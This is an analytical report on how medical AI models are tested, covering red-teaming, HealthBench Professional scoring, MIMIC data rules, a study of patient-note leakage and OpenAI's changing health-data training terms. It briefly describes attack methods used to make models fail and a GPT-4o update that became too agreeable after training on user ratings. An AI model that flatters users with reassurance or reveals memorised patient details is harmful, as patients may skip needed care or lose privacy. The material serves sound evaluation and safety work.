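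The program keeps trying after a correct answer and counts one wrong answer as a failure, so these results show that a persistent attacker can usually make such a model fail, not that most patients would receive bad advice. The automated graders also make mistakes. The hallucination grader classified about 82% of a set of test answers correctly.

Automation mainly produces variations on ideas that people have already had. Pan and colleagues limited the attacking program to the six kinds of change, which makes the results easier to interpret but means the program can't find kinds of failure that none of the six would provoke. They acknowledge that developers could train models to resist these particular attacks.

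### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI introduced HealthBench Professional in April 2026 together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version of its chatbot for medical work. The benchmark covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership. Physicians wrote the conversations, and in about a third of the examples they were trying to find the models' weaknesses. In the subtitle of its paper, OpenAI calls the conversations "real clinician chats", presumably meaning that real clinicians typed them, not that they include patients' charts.

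*InclusionMed* (Nie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an independent evaluation of medical benchmarks, describes how the test works. The test has 525 cases, each a conversation of one or more turns that stops where the model should reply. A grader compares the model's reply with a rubric, a list of criteria that physicians developed for that case. The scoring also adjusts for the reply's length, which can influence automated grading.

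*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion in OpenAI's original HealthBench carries positive or negative points. Suppose a physician enters the case of the man who stopped fluoxetine 11 days before his doctor considered linezolid. The rubric might give ten points for warning of serotonin syndrome and five for suggesting another antibiotic, and deduct ten for stating that there is no interaction. A model that gives the warning but suggests no alternative would earn ten of the 15 available points, or 67%. This score doesn't measure how much of the answer was wrong or how often the model would give patients wrong answers.

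The choice of cases makes the score still less like an error rate. OpenAI filtered the conversations so that the hardest ones were over-represented by a factor of 3.5. Suppose 10% of the original conversations were hard, and a model scores 40 on those and 90 on the rest. Its average on the original set would be

0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 90 = 85.

If the benchmark raises the share of hard conversations to 35%, the same model scores

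0.35 × 40 + 0.65 × 90 = 72.5.

The model is equally good in both calculations. Selecting for hard cases makes sense in a test meant to find weaknesses, because easy cases take up graders' time and reveal little. To estimate from the score how well the model would do in ordinary use, though, a hospital would have to know how common the hard cases were before selection and whether the original conversations resembled its own clinicians' questions.

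According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*, OpenAI also reported that physicians had rated 99.6% of the responses they reviewed, across care, documentation and research, as safe and accurate. This much more favorable figure is closer to an error rate, and it implies a problem in about one response in 250. At 10,000 questions a day, that would be 40 problem responses, if the reviewed conversations were typical and the physicians missed nothing.

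Newer models still have trouble with the benchmark. Nie and colleagues ran 22 models on it, eight times per case, and grouped the results by the skill each case required. Among the ten models that ranked highest in their wider evaluation, the median score was 69.1 for patient communication but only 48.8 for safety and ethics. Individual safety and ethics scores ranged from 21.0 to 62.5. Because of the enrichment, these figures are better for comparing models and skills than for predicting harm.

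A model with a high average score can also give a terrible answer. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues tested 11 models on 690 scenarios, chosen at random from 1,500 that three clinicians had prepared. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored zero on at least one scenario. OpenAI's GPT-5, which was itself one of the models tested, did the first round of grading. Human reviewers found that GPT-5 gave too much credit to answers about suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions that sounded kind but left out a safety step. The team worked for a company, John Snow Labs, so it was not a neutral tester, but this finding is a useful warning about any benchmark that relies on automated grading.

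### What invention captures

Testers can study rare dangers by inventing cases instead of searching hundreds of thousands of records for real ones. In a morning, a pharmacist can invent 20 patients who take an unusual pair of drugs, varying their doses, ages and kidney function.

Inventing cases also lets testers change one detail and keep the rest the same. Participants in the Stanford exercise gave models prompts that differed only in the patient's race, gender or name. For a patient who came in after a fall, a model included pain management in the plan when the patient was White but left it out when the patient was Black. In real records, two patients who differ in race usually differ in many other ways, so it is harder to identify what changed the answer.

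Invented notes can reproduce some of the mess of a real chart, so they can expose a model's errors without a real patient's record. One of the Stanford notes listed a caesarean section under past surgery, but the model's output described the patient as never having been pregnant. Another note mentioned near the end, by an abbreviation, that the patient was wearing compression devices to prevent blood clots, but the output described her as receiving no such treatment.

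The review *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* includes seven studies that used red-teaming and describes it as particularly valuable for finding new kinds of failure. That seems right for failures that developers had not considered but experienced clinicians would recognise, though it is less convincing for failures that would surprise the clinicians too.

### What invention misses

Real charts contain contradictions that are tedious to invent. Clinicians sometimes copy an earlier note and edit it, so an old mistake can stay in the chart for weeks. Chang and colleagues cite research attributing 2.6% of diagnostic errors at two large urban medical centres to copying and pasting. Suppose a patient stops taking warfarin, a blood thinner, but 14 daily notes still list it and only one records the change. A model has to work out that the single note is right. A clinician could invent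 this chart, but few volunteers at a two-hour workshop will write 15 notes, and anyone who does will be testing for an error they had already thought of.

A model that detects a drug allergy in a six-line case may miss it in hundreds of pages. The cases in HealthBench Professional also end after one reply, so if that reply is a sensible request for more information, the model never gets to use the answer. Only 79 of the 388 medical benchmarks that Nie and colleagues collected involved several rounds of interaction.

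A typed case can also bypass the faulty part of the system. If a tester writes that a man stopped fluoxetine 11 days ago, the model may well warn against linezolid. But if the hospital's software passes on only active prescriptions, the installed assistant never receives the fluoxetine record and still gives the wrong answer. To find this fault with an invented patient, the hospital would have to enter him and his stopped prescription in a test copy of its record system, so someone would already have to suspect that stopped drugs were a problem.

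Clinicians also tend to invent the kinds of patient they know. Nie and colleagues could identify a geographic setting for 338 of the tasks in the five benchmarks they used, and 318 of those were in the United States. None of the five benchmarks was mainly for testing help given to patients and the public. A specialist might never think to test a frightened patient's vague or mistaken description of a symptom, because another clinician has often put it into medical language before the specialist reads it.

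### Comparing invented and real cases

Published comparisons give only a rough idea of how much these gaps matter. Chang and colleagues compared their results with earlier studies, which found that about 17% to 18% of models' answers were inappropriate or unsafe when they simplified discharge summaries or replied to patients' messages. Rates in the Stanford exercise were slightly higher, at about 16% to 26% depending on the model. Chang and colleagues suggest that the conversational prompts and cluttered notes explain the difference. But the studies used different tasks and definitions of a bad answer, and the patients' messages in one of the earlier studies were also simulated.

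Tests on real material have had mixed results. Balazadeh and colleagues cite two large studies in which models performed poorly on real hospital cases, one covering diagnosis and treatment and the other covering emergency department decisions. They also cite a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered 66 real information requests that clinicians had sent to a specialist service. Reviewers judged none of the models' answers harmful, although most of those answers disagreed with the service's own. The type of task may therefore affect results as much as whether the patient is real.

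A hospital could make a cleaner comparison using its own failure cases. For each one, a clinician would write a chart for an invented patient with the same medical problem, and the hospital would run the same model several times on both charts. If the model failed on the real chart but passed on the invented one, the clinician would have left out whatever caused the error. The hospital could probably do this as part of its quality review, and it could publish the invented charts. But the most informative cases would be those in which the invented chart did not reproduce the error, and the hospital would have to keep the real charts for those cases private.

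### Publishing and repeating the tests

The best reply to these objections is that anyone can check a test made of invented cases, without negotiating with hospitals for records. Chang and colleagues put their whole dataset online, with the reviewers' comments. Pan and colleagues later used 131 of its prompts to test 15 models for hallucinations. HealthBench Professional is open to similar checks, and Nie and colleagues could run it on competing companies' models without relying on OpenAI's figures.

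Many benchmarks are hard to repeat. Nie and colleagues found that only 104 of their 388 candidate benchmarks came with enough material to be reproduced directly. Privacy may explain some of the omissions, since some of the candidates were not made of invented cases, but a test-maker can also fail to release the scoring instructions or the software.

Publishing the cases also lets developers train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and a higher score may then reflect memory more than medical skill. Nie and colleagues keep one of their tests private, a set of 312 diagnostic puzzles adapted from case reports that Massachusetts General Hospital doctors had published in a medical journal. This makes it harder for developers to train on the adapted versions, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the test. Automated red-teaming offers a compromise, since the starting questions can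 stay public while the program rewrites them for each run. Two laboratories would then use the same method but not exactly the same questions, so they would need many runs to tell a real difference between models from chance variation in the rewrites.

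## Testing models on real hospital records: MIMIC and Stanford

Testers need real charts to find errors that clinicians would not think to invent, but few testers use them. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which only 5% of evaluations of medical language models used real patient records. A researcher without a hospital's cooperation can use MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a large set of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. HIPAA does not treat properly de-identified data as PHI, so it hardly limits what the researcher may do with them. The limits come from a contract, and they matter most when the researcher wants to test a model that runs on an outside company's computers.

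### What MIMIC contains

The current version, MIMIC-IV, covers 364,627 people who came to the hospital's emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024). It includes their laboratory results, prescriptions, doses and billing codes. Johnson and colleagues deliberately did not clean the data, so implausible values and other quirks of hospital record-keeping remain.

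MIMIC also preserves the time between events. Johnson and colleagues shifted all of a patient's dates into the 22nd century by the same random number of days, so the 11-day gap that mattered in the fluoxetine case would remain. *MIMIC-IV-ED* (2023), which describes the linked emergency department records, says the data comply with HIPAA's safe harbor, so the dataset's creators evidently do not count an interval as part of a date.

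Some errors are still hard to study with MIMIC. Each patient's dates are shifted by a different amount, and researchers know when the care took place only to within about three years, so they can't check whether a problem began in the week the hospital changed its software. According to MIT's documentation, the free-text notes are discharge summaries and radiology reports, with underscores in place of identifiers. A drug that staff wrongly copied from one daily note to the next for two weeks might never appear in the discharge summary.

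### Access and the data use agreement

PhysioNet, a repository run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), distributes MIMIC free of charge. To get access, applicants must complete a training course on research with human subjects, apply for "credentialed" status and sign a data use agreement. Students and postdocs must also name a supervisor as a reference. Georgia Tech's *May 12, 2026 CoE and BME co-Sponsored Biomedical STAR-AI Makerspace Hackathon* (2026) told participants that approval could take several business days. A month later, PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026) warned of significant delays because of staffing changes.

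In the agreement, researchers promise not to try to identify anyone in the data and not to share their access. PhysioNet also requires them to report any identifying details they find and to release their code if they publish results openly. These duties continue after the agreement ends.

Researchers may use MIMIC data only for scientific research. HIPAA, by contrast, restricts quality review less than research. A hospital that wanted to use MIMIC only to choose between two products would have to explain why that was research.

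### Sending MIMIC to a hosted model

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic host their leading models themselves or through cloud providers, so a researcher who wants to test one on a MIMIC chart has to send the chart to the host. This looks very much like the sharing that the agreement forbids.

PhysioNet's first guidance, *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023), ruled out ChatGPT and OpenAI's own programming interface (API) but suggested Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini on Vertex AI, and Anthropic's Claude as alternatives. Azure users had to opt out of human review.

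PhysioNet's current rules, in *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), require that an outside service retain none of the data, and strongly recommend running a model locally instead. Anyone who still uses a cloud service should verify that the provider won't train on the data or let its staff read them. PhysioNet warns that a service advertised as "zero data retention" may still retain data through logging or caching, and tells researchers to avoid any service they cannot fully verify. It neither recommends providers nor checks their services itself, so the researcher bears the risk.

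The rules are also hard to interpret because they still say that the agreement prohibits sending the data through APIs, and then explain how to choose an API. PhysioNet apparently accepts a service that doesn't retain the data, but a cautious university lawyer might apply the prohibition as written.

Running a model locally avoids this problem, but researchers can't do this with the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which the companies do not offer for download. When Bedi and colleagues looked at smaller open models, their local machines did not have enough memory for the longest patient histories. The three small models they tried on public tests scored between 0.01 and 0.091 out of 1 on medical calculations. A bigger budget would help with the hardware, but researchers still couldn't test the closed models that many hospitals use.

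### What the provider stops seeing

PhysioNet only recommends preventing human review, but on Azure, meeting its retention requirement prevents it anyway because the provider stores nothing for reviewers to read. According to Microsoft documentation quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Microsoft Employees Might Review* (2024), the service stored prompts and answers for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse, and employees could read those that an automated system had flagged. If Microsoft approved a customer's request to turn this monitoring off, it stored nothing. This is the only way to get zero retention on Azure, according to an answer on Microsoft's support forum.

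According to Microsoft's *Limited access*, this setting is available only to customers and partners that a Microsoft account team manages or that belong to an eligible programme, with stricter criteria for some advanced models. A large university hospital may well qualify, but a doctoral student with a personal account probably won't.

Microsoft acknowledges in *Abuse monitoring* that it may detect misuse less accurately without human review. It still notifies customers of possible abuse, and its *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* describes filters that check prompts and answers for harmful content in real time.

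PhysioNet argued in 2023 that harmful output and misuse were unlikely when people were processing sensitive data of this kind. That is plausible for someone summarising charts, but less convincing for a red team, which may ask for a lethal dose or try to make the model reveal a secret. An automated filter can flag such a test as an attack, and no employee can read the stored conversation to check.

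For medical safety, losing failure cases probably matters more than losing abuse monitoring, which looks for misuse and would be unlikely to catch a wrong antibiotic even when fully enabled. If a researcher finds that a model recommends the wrong antibiotic for a MIMIC patient, the provider has no copy of the prompt and the researcher isn't allowed to send one. An engineer at the provider could apply for access to MIMIC. The researcher could then send the instructions given to the model and the patient's MIMIC number, which the engineer could use to look up the chart. The engineer would still have to argue that repairing a commercial product is scientific research.

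Researchers can share failure cases with each other more easily. Under PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), they should treat anything derived from MIMIC as sensitive and share it on PhysioNet under the original agreement. A second laboratory that wants to check a result therefore needs only one set of credentials to access both the original data and the failure cases.

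### A contract instead of a statute

A researcher who pastes a properly de-identified MIMIC chart into ChatGPT breaks the agreement with PhysioNet but not HIPAA's Privacy Rule. HIPAA's exceptions don't excuse the breach, because a review board's waiver cannot release anyone from that agreement. But PhysioNet can change its guidance without waiting for Congress or HHS, as it did in 2025.

The contract also reduces the harm if the software that removes names from the notes misses one, because it bans users from identifying patients and requires them to report leftover identifiers. PhysioNet would lose much of that protection if copies of the notes accumulated on the servers of companies that had never signed the agreement. The rule is harder to justify for a provider that has reliably deleted everything, and the 2025 guidance seems to allow for that case.

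### Identifiable notes in a controlled environment

Researchers working inside an institution's own secure systems can sometimes use a hosted model on much more sensitive records. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) studied 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients of 192 small family medicine practices across the United States. The practices were outside Stanford's hospital system, but Stanford's review board approved the study and waived patients' consent, and a data use agreement governed the notes. The text never left a controlled computing environment. The team judged the results with a secure instance of OpenAI's GPT-5, which it describes as explicitly approved for use with protected health information.

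The team tested whether a model trained on patients' notes would reveal sensitive information about them. It further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on the notes. It then gave the model some facts about a patient, had it write a clinical note, and checked that note for copied text and for six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder, abortion and HIV. The team supplied more facts to represent attackers with better access. A casual acquaintance might know a patient's age and job, while someone who saw an appointment reminder would know the date, the doctor and the clinic.

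Age and sex alone make some diagnoses more likely, so a model can guess a diagnosis correctly without having memorised anything. For each diagnosis, Ronaghi and colleagues therefore compared 200 patients whose notes were in the training data with 200 whose notes were not, and matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes. About half of each group had the diagnosis.

The table shows how well the model's output separated patients with a diagnosis from those without it, among patients in the training data. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

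| What the attacker knows | Average of six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, job, number of children | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| The same, plus name and some medicines | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor, clinic | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Appointment details plus the reason for the visit | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
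| Appointment details, reason and history of the illness | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

When the model had appointment details, the average score was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data than for the matched patients outside it. With less information, the two groups scored almost the same. Appointment details also led the model to copy at least one passage from the patient's real notes in 95.9% of its outputs, and those outputs drew on an average of 2.81 different notes.

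Of the text the model copied, 36% was harmless template wording, such as a standard list of symptoms that the patient did not have. A privacy test that counts every copied phrase as a leak would therefore exaggerate the danger. But repeating text across notes probably made the model more likely to memorise private details. Among the copied passages that were revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes.

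The diagnosis scores also need careful interpretation. They cover only outputs that mentioned the diagnosis. When the model had appointment details and indicated that a patient had had an abortion, it was right 98% of the time. But about half the patients in that test had had an abortion, compared with 7.8% in the full training set. If the model made errors at the same rates across the full set, roughly 80% of its positive answers would be correct, which is still alarming.

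Ronaghi and colleagues acknowledge that de-identifying the notes before training might reduce the leakage. They tested only one model, which had not had the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Their results therefore show that serious leakage can happen, but not how often it happens in hospital products. The results still lend some support to the proposal to treat models trained on PHI as protected, and to PhysioNet's rule that models derived from MIMIC are sensitive.

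MIMIC could not have replaced these notes because it contains no names or real appointment dates for an attacker to use, and its users promise not to identify anyone. *MedPriv-Bench* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) avoids real charts by adding invented private details to published case reports, then testing whether models repeat them when answering medical questions. This avoids the legal barriers to distributing hospital records, and anyone can download the benchmark. But it tests whether a model reveals private details from a chart it is given, not whether it has memorised a real patient's records. Guan and colleagues also acknowledge that case reports are tidier than hospital notes.

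### MedHELM's public and private tests

Bedi and colleagues' MedHELM is a suite of 37 tests, built mainly at Stanford, that covers work such as writing notes, answering patients' messages, assigning billing codes and deciding on referrals. The team consulted 29 clinicians about which tasks to include. Many of the new tests use real patient records, and outsiders' access varies. The table combines the paper's counts with the access rules in the *MedHELM* documentation from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM).

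| Access | Tests | Who can rerun them |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 16 | Anyone |
| Gated | 7 | People with approval from the data's distributor, such as PhysioNet |
| Private | 14 | Authorised members of the organisation that holds the data |

An outsider can therefore rerun 43% of the tests without permission and 62% with the right credentials. The 62% figure may be too high for hosted models, because a researcher with access to a PhysioNet test also needs a service that meets PhysioNet's retention rule.

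Outsiders can submit a model for the private tests, which the Stanford team runs in its secure environment before publishing the scores. This is useful, but it doesn't let anyone check the overall ranking independently. In the 2026 paper, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini each won 66% of their comparisons with other models, and two versions of Claude won 63%. All of these models are now old. Someone who could run only 23 of the 37 tests might easily have ranked them differently.

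*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) criticises MedHELM as "largely restricted to proprietary datasets" and offers 30 open tests instead. The criticism is a little strong, since 23 of MedHELM's tests are public or gated. It is fairer for administrative work, where the models scored worst (0.53 to 0.63 out of 1). No suitable tests existed for tasks such as sorting referrals, so MedHELM's team made private ones from Stanford's data. Outsiders therefore can't examine the referrals the models got wrong.

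### Realistic tests that outsiders cannot inspect

Access to the errors matters because the answer key can be wrong. Bedi and colleagues found that some reference answers in a test based on MIMIC radiology reports contained facts from the patient's record that the model was not given. Removing the doubtful cases did not change the ranking. Warner and colleagues noticed that some newer models could correct poor reference answers. Any credentialed user can find such mistakes in a gated test, while everyone depends on the team that made a private test to find them.

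Grading raises a similar problem. In MedHELM, three AI models grade free-text answers, and the team compared their grades with clinicians' on only two of the 13 tests that need such grading. Overall, the AI graders' agreement with clinicians was 0.47 (1 would be perfect), against 0.43 between clinicians. The team's preprint, *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), splits the results by test. The AI graders scored 0.63 and the clinicians 0.52 on answers to patients' questions, but the AI graders scored only 0.31 and the clinicians 0.46 on clinical notes. These figures are very uncertain because they come from only 56 answers in all. Outsiders could get firmer figures for the public tests by grading more answers themselves, but they cannot do this for the private ones.

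Publishing a model's result on each question helps where the questions are already public. Stanford AIMS's *MedHELM Medbullets* shows which of about 300 questions each of 13 models got right. But the questions are in the style of a licensing exam, so a hospital can learn much less from them about how a model handles its charts.

Keeping a test private keeps its charts out of training data and also helps researchers check results on public tests. If a model does much better on a public test than on a private test of the same skill, its training data may have included the public questions. The MIMIC team took a similar precaution in 2022, when it withdrew the records of 15,748 patients, about 5% of the total, to keep as an internal test set.

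Gated access looks like the better compromise for most of these tests. It makes models less likely to be accidentally trained on the tests than open publication would, and it lets a sceptical clinician read the chart, the model's answer and the answer key together. Bedi and colleagues cite privacy, regulatory compliance and keeping test data out of training as reasons for keeping 14 datasets private. But they describe the patient records in their study as de-identified. If the records meet HIPAA's de-identification standard, the Privacy Rule would not prevent Stanford from offering its own charts to outside researchers under an agreement like PhysioNet's. Stanford would have to accept some risk that a name remained in the charts, and the records from partners in India and Nigeria would need separate permission.

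## User feedback in ChatGPT's consumer and hospital health products

A hospital needs a legal basis to let an AI company learn from a patient's chart, but the patient can give the company the same chart through an app. OpenAI's Health in ChatGPT lets people in the United States connect their medical records to the chatbot and ask about them, while hospital staff use ChatGPT for Healthcare at work. OpenAI excludes hospital customers' content from training, so a doctor's corrections to the model's answers do not help to improve it. Until November 2026, OpenAI also promised not to train on consumers' conversations about their connected records. It now allows itself to do so unless the user has turned model training off, so a patient's corrections may help to improve the model.

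### How the consumer terms changed

The consumer product began as a separate space inside ChatGPT, with its own files and memories (facts that ChatGPT keeps about a user for later conversations). In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (7 January 2026), OpenAI promised not to use conversations in that space to train its foundation models, the general models behind its products. The promise applied even if the user had connected no records.

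Only a small group of early users had access to the separate health space, and more than 70% of their health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). On 23 July the company began offering the product to adults across the United States and let ChatGPT draw on connected records in any conversation. It promised not to train on conversations that used the records, "regardless of the model-training setting you choose for ChatGPT". Other health conversations followed the user's ordinary setting. A new user in July who typed in symptoms without connecting any records therefore could not get the guarantee against training that had been available to such a user in January.

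The July promise lasted about four months. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* still repeated it on 3 November. The *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated 19 November, continues to exclude synced records from training, but it now allows OpenAI to train on conversations that refer to those records, and on content derived from them, depending on the user's settings.

| Terms | Synced records | Conversations that use them | Other health conversations |
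|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January 2026 | No training | No training | No training inside the Health space; ordinary setting elsewhere |
| 23 July 2026 | No training | No training | Ordinary setting |
| 19 November 2026 | No training | Ordinary setting | Ordinary setting |

The published terms thus changed between 3 and 19 November, most likely on the 19th. *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI also extended Health to Android phones, its desktop app and its always-on assistants, Dots, on the 19th. The notice leaves open whether the new terms also apply to conversations people had under the July promise.

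### What happens by default

ChatGPT trains on consumer users' chats by default, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), an article on a small site critical of the industry. Users can opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" or by filing a request through OpenAI's privacy portal, but neither affects data that OpenAI has already used. Business customers are opted out by default. The article also describes a September discussion in which users reported finding the setting back on after an app update or a change of plan. These reports are anecdotal, and OpenAI says it respects opt-outs.

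The November notice directs users to the same switch and does not mention a separate one for health. If the usual default applies, OpenAI may now be using the conversations of someone who connected her records in August and never opened the settings page, even though it had told her it would not.

A user may not always know which conversations draw on her medical records. In July, ChatGPT asked by default before it used connected records. OpenAI says that since September, new connections have followed the user's general plugin setting, which defaults to "Allow low-risk actions". That setting presumably lets ChatGPT read the records without asking each time. One of OpenAI's examples is finding a restaurant that accommodates an allergy. A user who asks only for somewhere to eat could therefore get an answer based on her medical records, and that conversation could then go into training.

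### Why excluding the synced records matters less than it seems

Suppose the man who stopped fluoxetine had gone home with a linezolid prescription, connected his records to ChatGPT and asked whether the antibiotic was safe. If ChatGPT found the fluoxetine in his records, its reply would probably include the drug's name, when he stopped taking it and an explanation of the danger. OpenAI can't train on the synced fluoxetine prescription, but it may train on a reply that repeats the relevant part of it.

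If ChatGPT overlooks the fluoxetine, the conversation contains only his question and a reassuring answer. The evidence of the mistake stays in the synced records, which OpenAI has promised not to train on. He may thank ChatGPT and give the answer a thumbs-up. Under these terms, OpenAI can therefore train on private details that the model used correctly in a conversation, but not on the details it missed, which an engineer would need to see. The exclusion applies to training, so OpenAI might still inspect the records behind a reported error, but its notice doesn't list model testing among the uses of connected data.

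The conversation becomes much more useful if the man returns to say that his pharmacist objected. Patients can also correct errors in the chart. OpenAI warns that the chart may still list a medicine the patient has stopped taking, and invites users to tell ChatGPT when something has changed. Clinicians can't easily supply this feedback, because often only the patient knows which tablets he actually takes.

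### The law that applies to each product

When a hospital puts a chart into ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI handles it as the hospital's business associate under HIPAA. According to its earlier help page *What is ChatGPT Health?*, OpenAI offers the required business associate agreement for that product. It does not train on hospital content, so it avoids the question of whether a business associate may retrain its own product on PHI. Other vendors may negotiate broader reuse rights. When a patient connects the same chart to the consumer product, OpenAI is working for the patient, so HIPAA does not apply and the company offers no business associate agreement.

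Consumer protection law applies instead. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, including broken privacy promises. It also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which covers apps that can draw health information from several sources. Health in ChatGPT appears to fit that description. The FTC's *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices* (2021) explains that an app which discloses sensitive health information without the user's authorisation has had a breach. The company must then notify its users, the FTC and in some cases the media, or face civil penalties. The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023, against GoodRx, a drug discount service that had shared users' health data with advertising companies.

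The breach rule fits training poorly because OpenAI does not share the conversation with an outsider when it trains its own model. The rule might matter more if the model later repeated a user's details to someone else. The FTC's general powers are more relevant to the November change. In 2024, FTC staff warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly rewrites its privacy terms to allow AI training, especially on data it already holds. OpenAI would therefore face less legal risk if it applied the new terms only to later conversations and clearly told users about the change.

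Washington State's My Health My Data Act goes further. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the information may count as consumer health data under that act and a similar Nevada law. The Washington act requires a company to get consent to collect health data beyond what it needs to provide the product or service a person requested. It defines "collect" broadly enough to include processing data the company already has. Consent must be specific and opt-in, and accepting general terms of use is not enough. People can also sue under the state's consumer protection law.

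A training setting that is on by default is hard to reconcile with this. OpenAI might reply that it obtains consent when a user connects an account, or that it de-identifies conversations before training and the act does not cover de-identified data. It might also argue that improving the model is part of the service, but that looks weak because ChatGPT answered questions about connected records for months while OpenAI promised not to train on those conversations.

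The question has not arisen in Europe for this product because OpenAI excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom from the January launch and offered the July version only in the United States. OpenAI gave no reason, but the GDPR's restrictions on health data are a plausible one.

### The HIPAA rule of November 2026

On the day of OpenAI's notice, HHS published Privacy Rule amendments that will help patients move their records into apps. The timing looks like a coincidence, since HHS had proposed the changes nearly six years earlier (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). Providers will have 15 calendar days to answer a patient's request for records, down from 30, and access through a portal or app will be free. They have until 19 July 2027 to comply, six months after the rule takes effect (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*).

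HHS argued that some of the old standards discouraged patients from getting their records and made care harder to coordinate, according to GAO. Paula Stannard, who directs the HHS office that enforces HIPAA, said she was "convinced" that the rule would improve data sharing (Hughes (2026), *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*). Kristen Valdes and Lisa Bari, who both work in health data, also welcomed the rule and asked for simpler identity checks and records that AI can use, according to Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026). Valdes heads b.well, the company OpenAI chose to connect its January product to American providers, so she has a commercial interest in this.

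Patients could connect their records to ChatGPT before the amendments, so the rule mainly removes delay and expense. It also doesn't extend HIPAA's protections to records once they are in the app. A university team may need a review board's waiver to study a chart, while an AI company can receive the same chart free of charge because the patient asked for the transfer. That difference is defensible, since the patient chose to share the chart and the patients in the research study were not given a choice. But a patient who shares a record to get help with a blood test result hasn't necessarily agreed to its use in training a model.

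Safety researchers could also use the patient's right of access. Volunteers who had received a wrong answer could request their charts and give them to an independent laboratory, together with the conversation. The charts would provide far more context for the failure than the conversation alone. Volunteers would not be typical patients, so this would work better for explaining errors than for estimating how common they are.

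### Physicians who rate the model's answers

OpenAI also recruits physicians to judge its models' answers, which gives it medical feedback without using anyone's chart. By January 2026, more than 260 physicians with experience of practising in 60 countries had given feedback over 600,000 times across 30 areas of focus. OpenAI says they had worked with it over two years to establish what makes an answer helpful or potentially harmful. Over that period, each physician gave feedback about 2,300 times on average, or roughly three times a day. By July, OpenAI was working with hundreds of physicians on realistic scenarios and scoring rubrics, and it reported that every GPT-5.6 model had beaten GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional.

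These physicians can recognise a dangerous answer that a patient would accept. OpenAI can ask several of them to judge the same answer, or direct them to a subject where the model is weak. OpenAI says physicians tested Health extensively before its release, including the models' performance with connected health data. It also runs red-team exercises on the safeguards that stop ChatGPT from sharing connected information inappropriately with other apps.

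A physician who rates an answer for OpenAI lacks information that a physician treating the patient has. Suppose a hospital doctor asks ChatGPT for Healthcare to summarise a chart and the summary leaves out a kidney transplant. The doctor may notice because she met the patient that morning, but a hired reviewer who sees only the summary has no reason to suspect an omission. The doctor may also learn a week later that the treatment failed, by which time the reviewer has usually moved on to another answer.

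Even 600,000 ratings are few compared with the number of people who ask ChatGPT health questions. In July, OpenAI put that number at more than 300 million a week. If one in 500 of them rated an answer, they would produce 600,000 ratings in a week. Suppose a rare error occurs once in 100,000 answers. Physicians rating a typical sample of 600,000 answers would see it about six times. If 300 million people each asked one question in a week, about 3,000 of them would see it.

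But most of those 3,000 people would not know the answer was wrong. A thumbs-up also shows only that the user liked an answer, and people tend to like reassurance. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too agreeable. It later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. A health assistant trained too heavily on consumers' approval could learn to tell worried people that they don't need to see a doctor.

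### Does weaker protection lead to more learning?

OpenAI gets feedback more freely from its consumer health product, where the law protects patients less, than from its hospital product, so its models learn more from consumers than from clinicians at work. The law explains only part of this difference.

HIPAA can't be the only reason OpenAI excludes hospital content, because OpenAI also excludes content by default from business customers that aren't subject to HIPAA, such as law firms and banks. Large customers can refuse a contract that lets a supplier learn from their work, while a person with a free account can only accept the terms, change the setting or leave. Bargaining power therefore probably matters as much as privacy law. HIPAA strengthens a hospital's position because the hospital's lawyers would have to justify any broader permission.

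OpenAI promised in July not to use the conversations and withdrew the promise in November. HIPAA was no stricter towards the consumer product in July, so the law does not explain the timing either. Weak federal protection allowed OpenAI to make the change but did not require it. Consumer protection is also stricter than hospital protection in one respect, because Washington requires opt-in consent while HIPAA lets a hospital use charts for its own quality review without asking patients.

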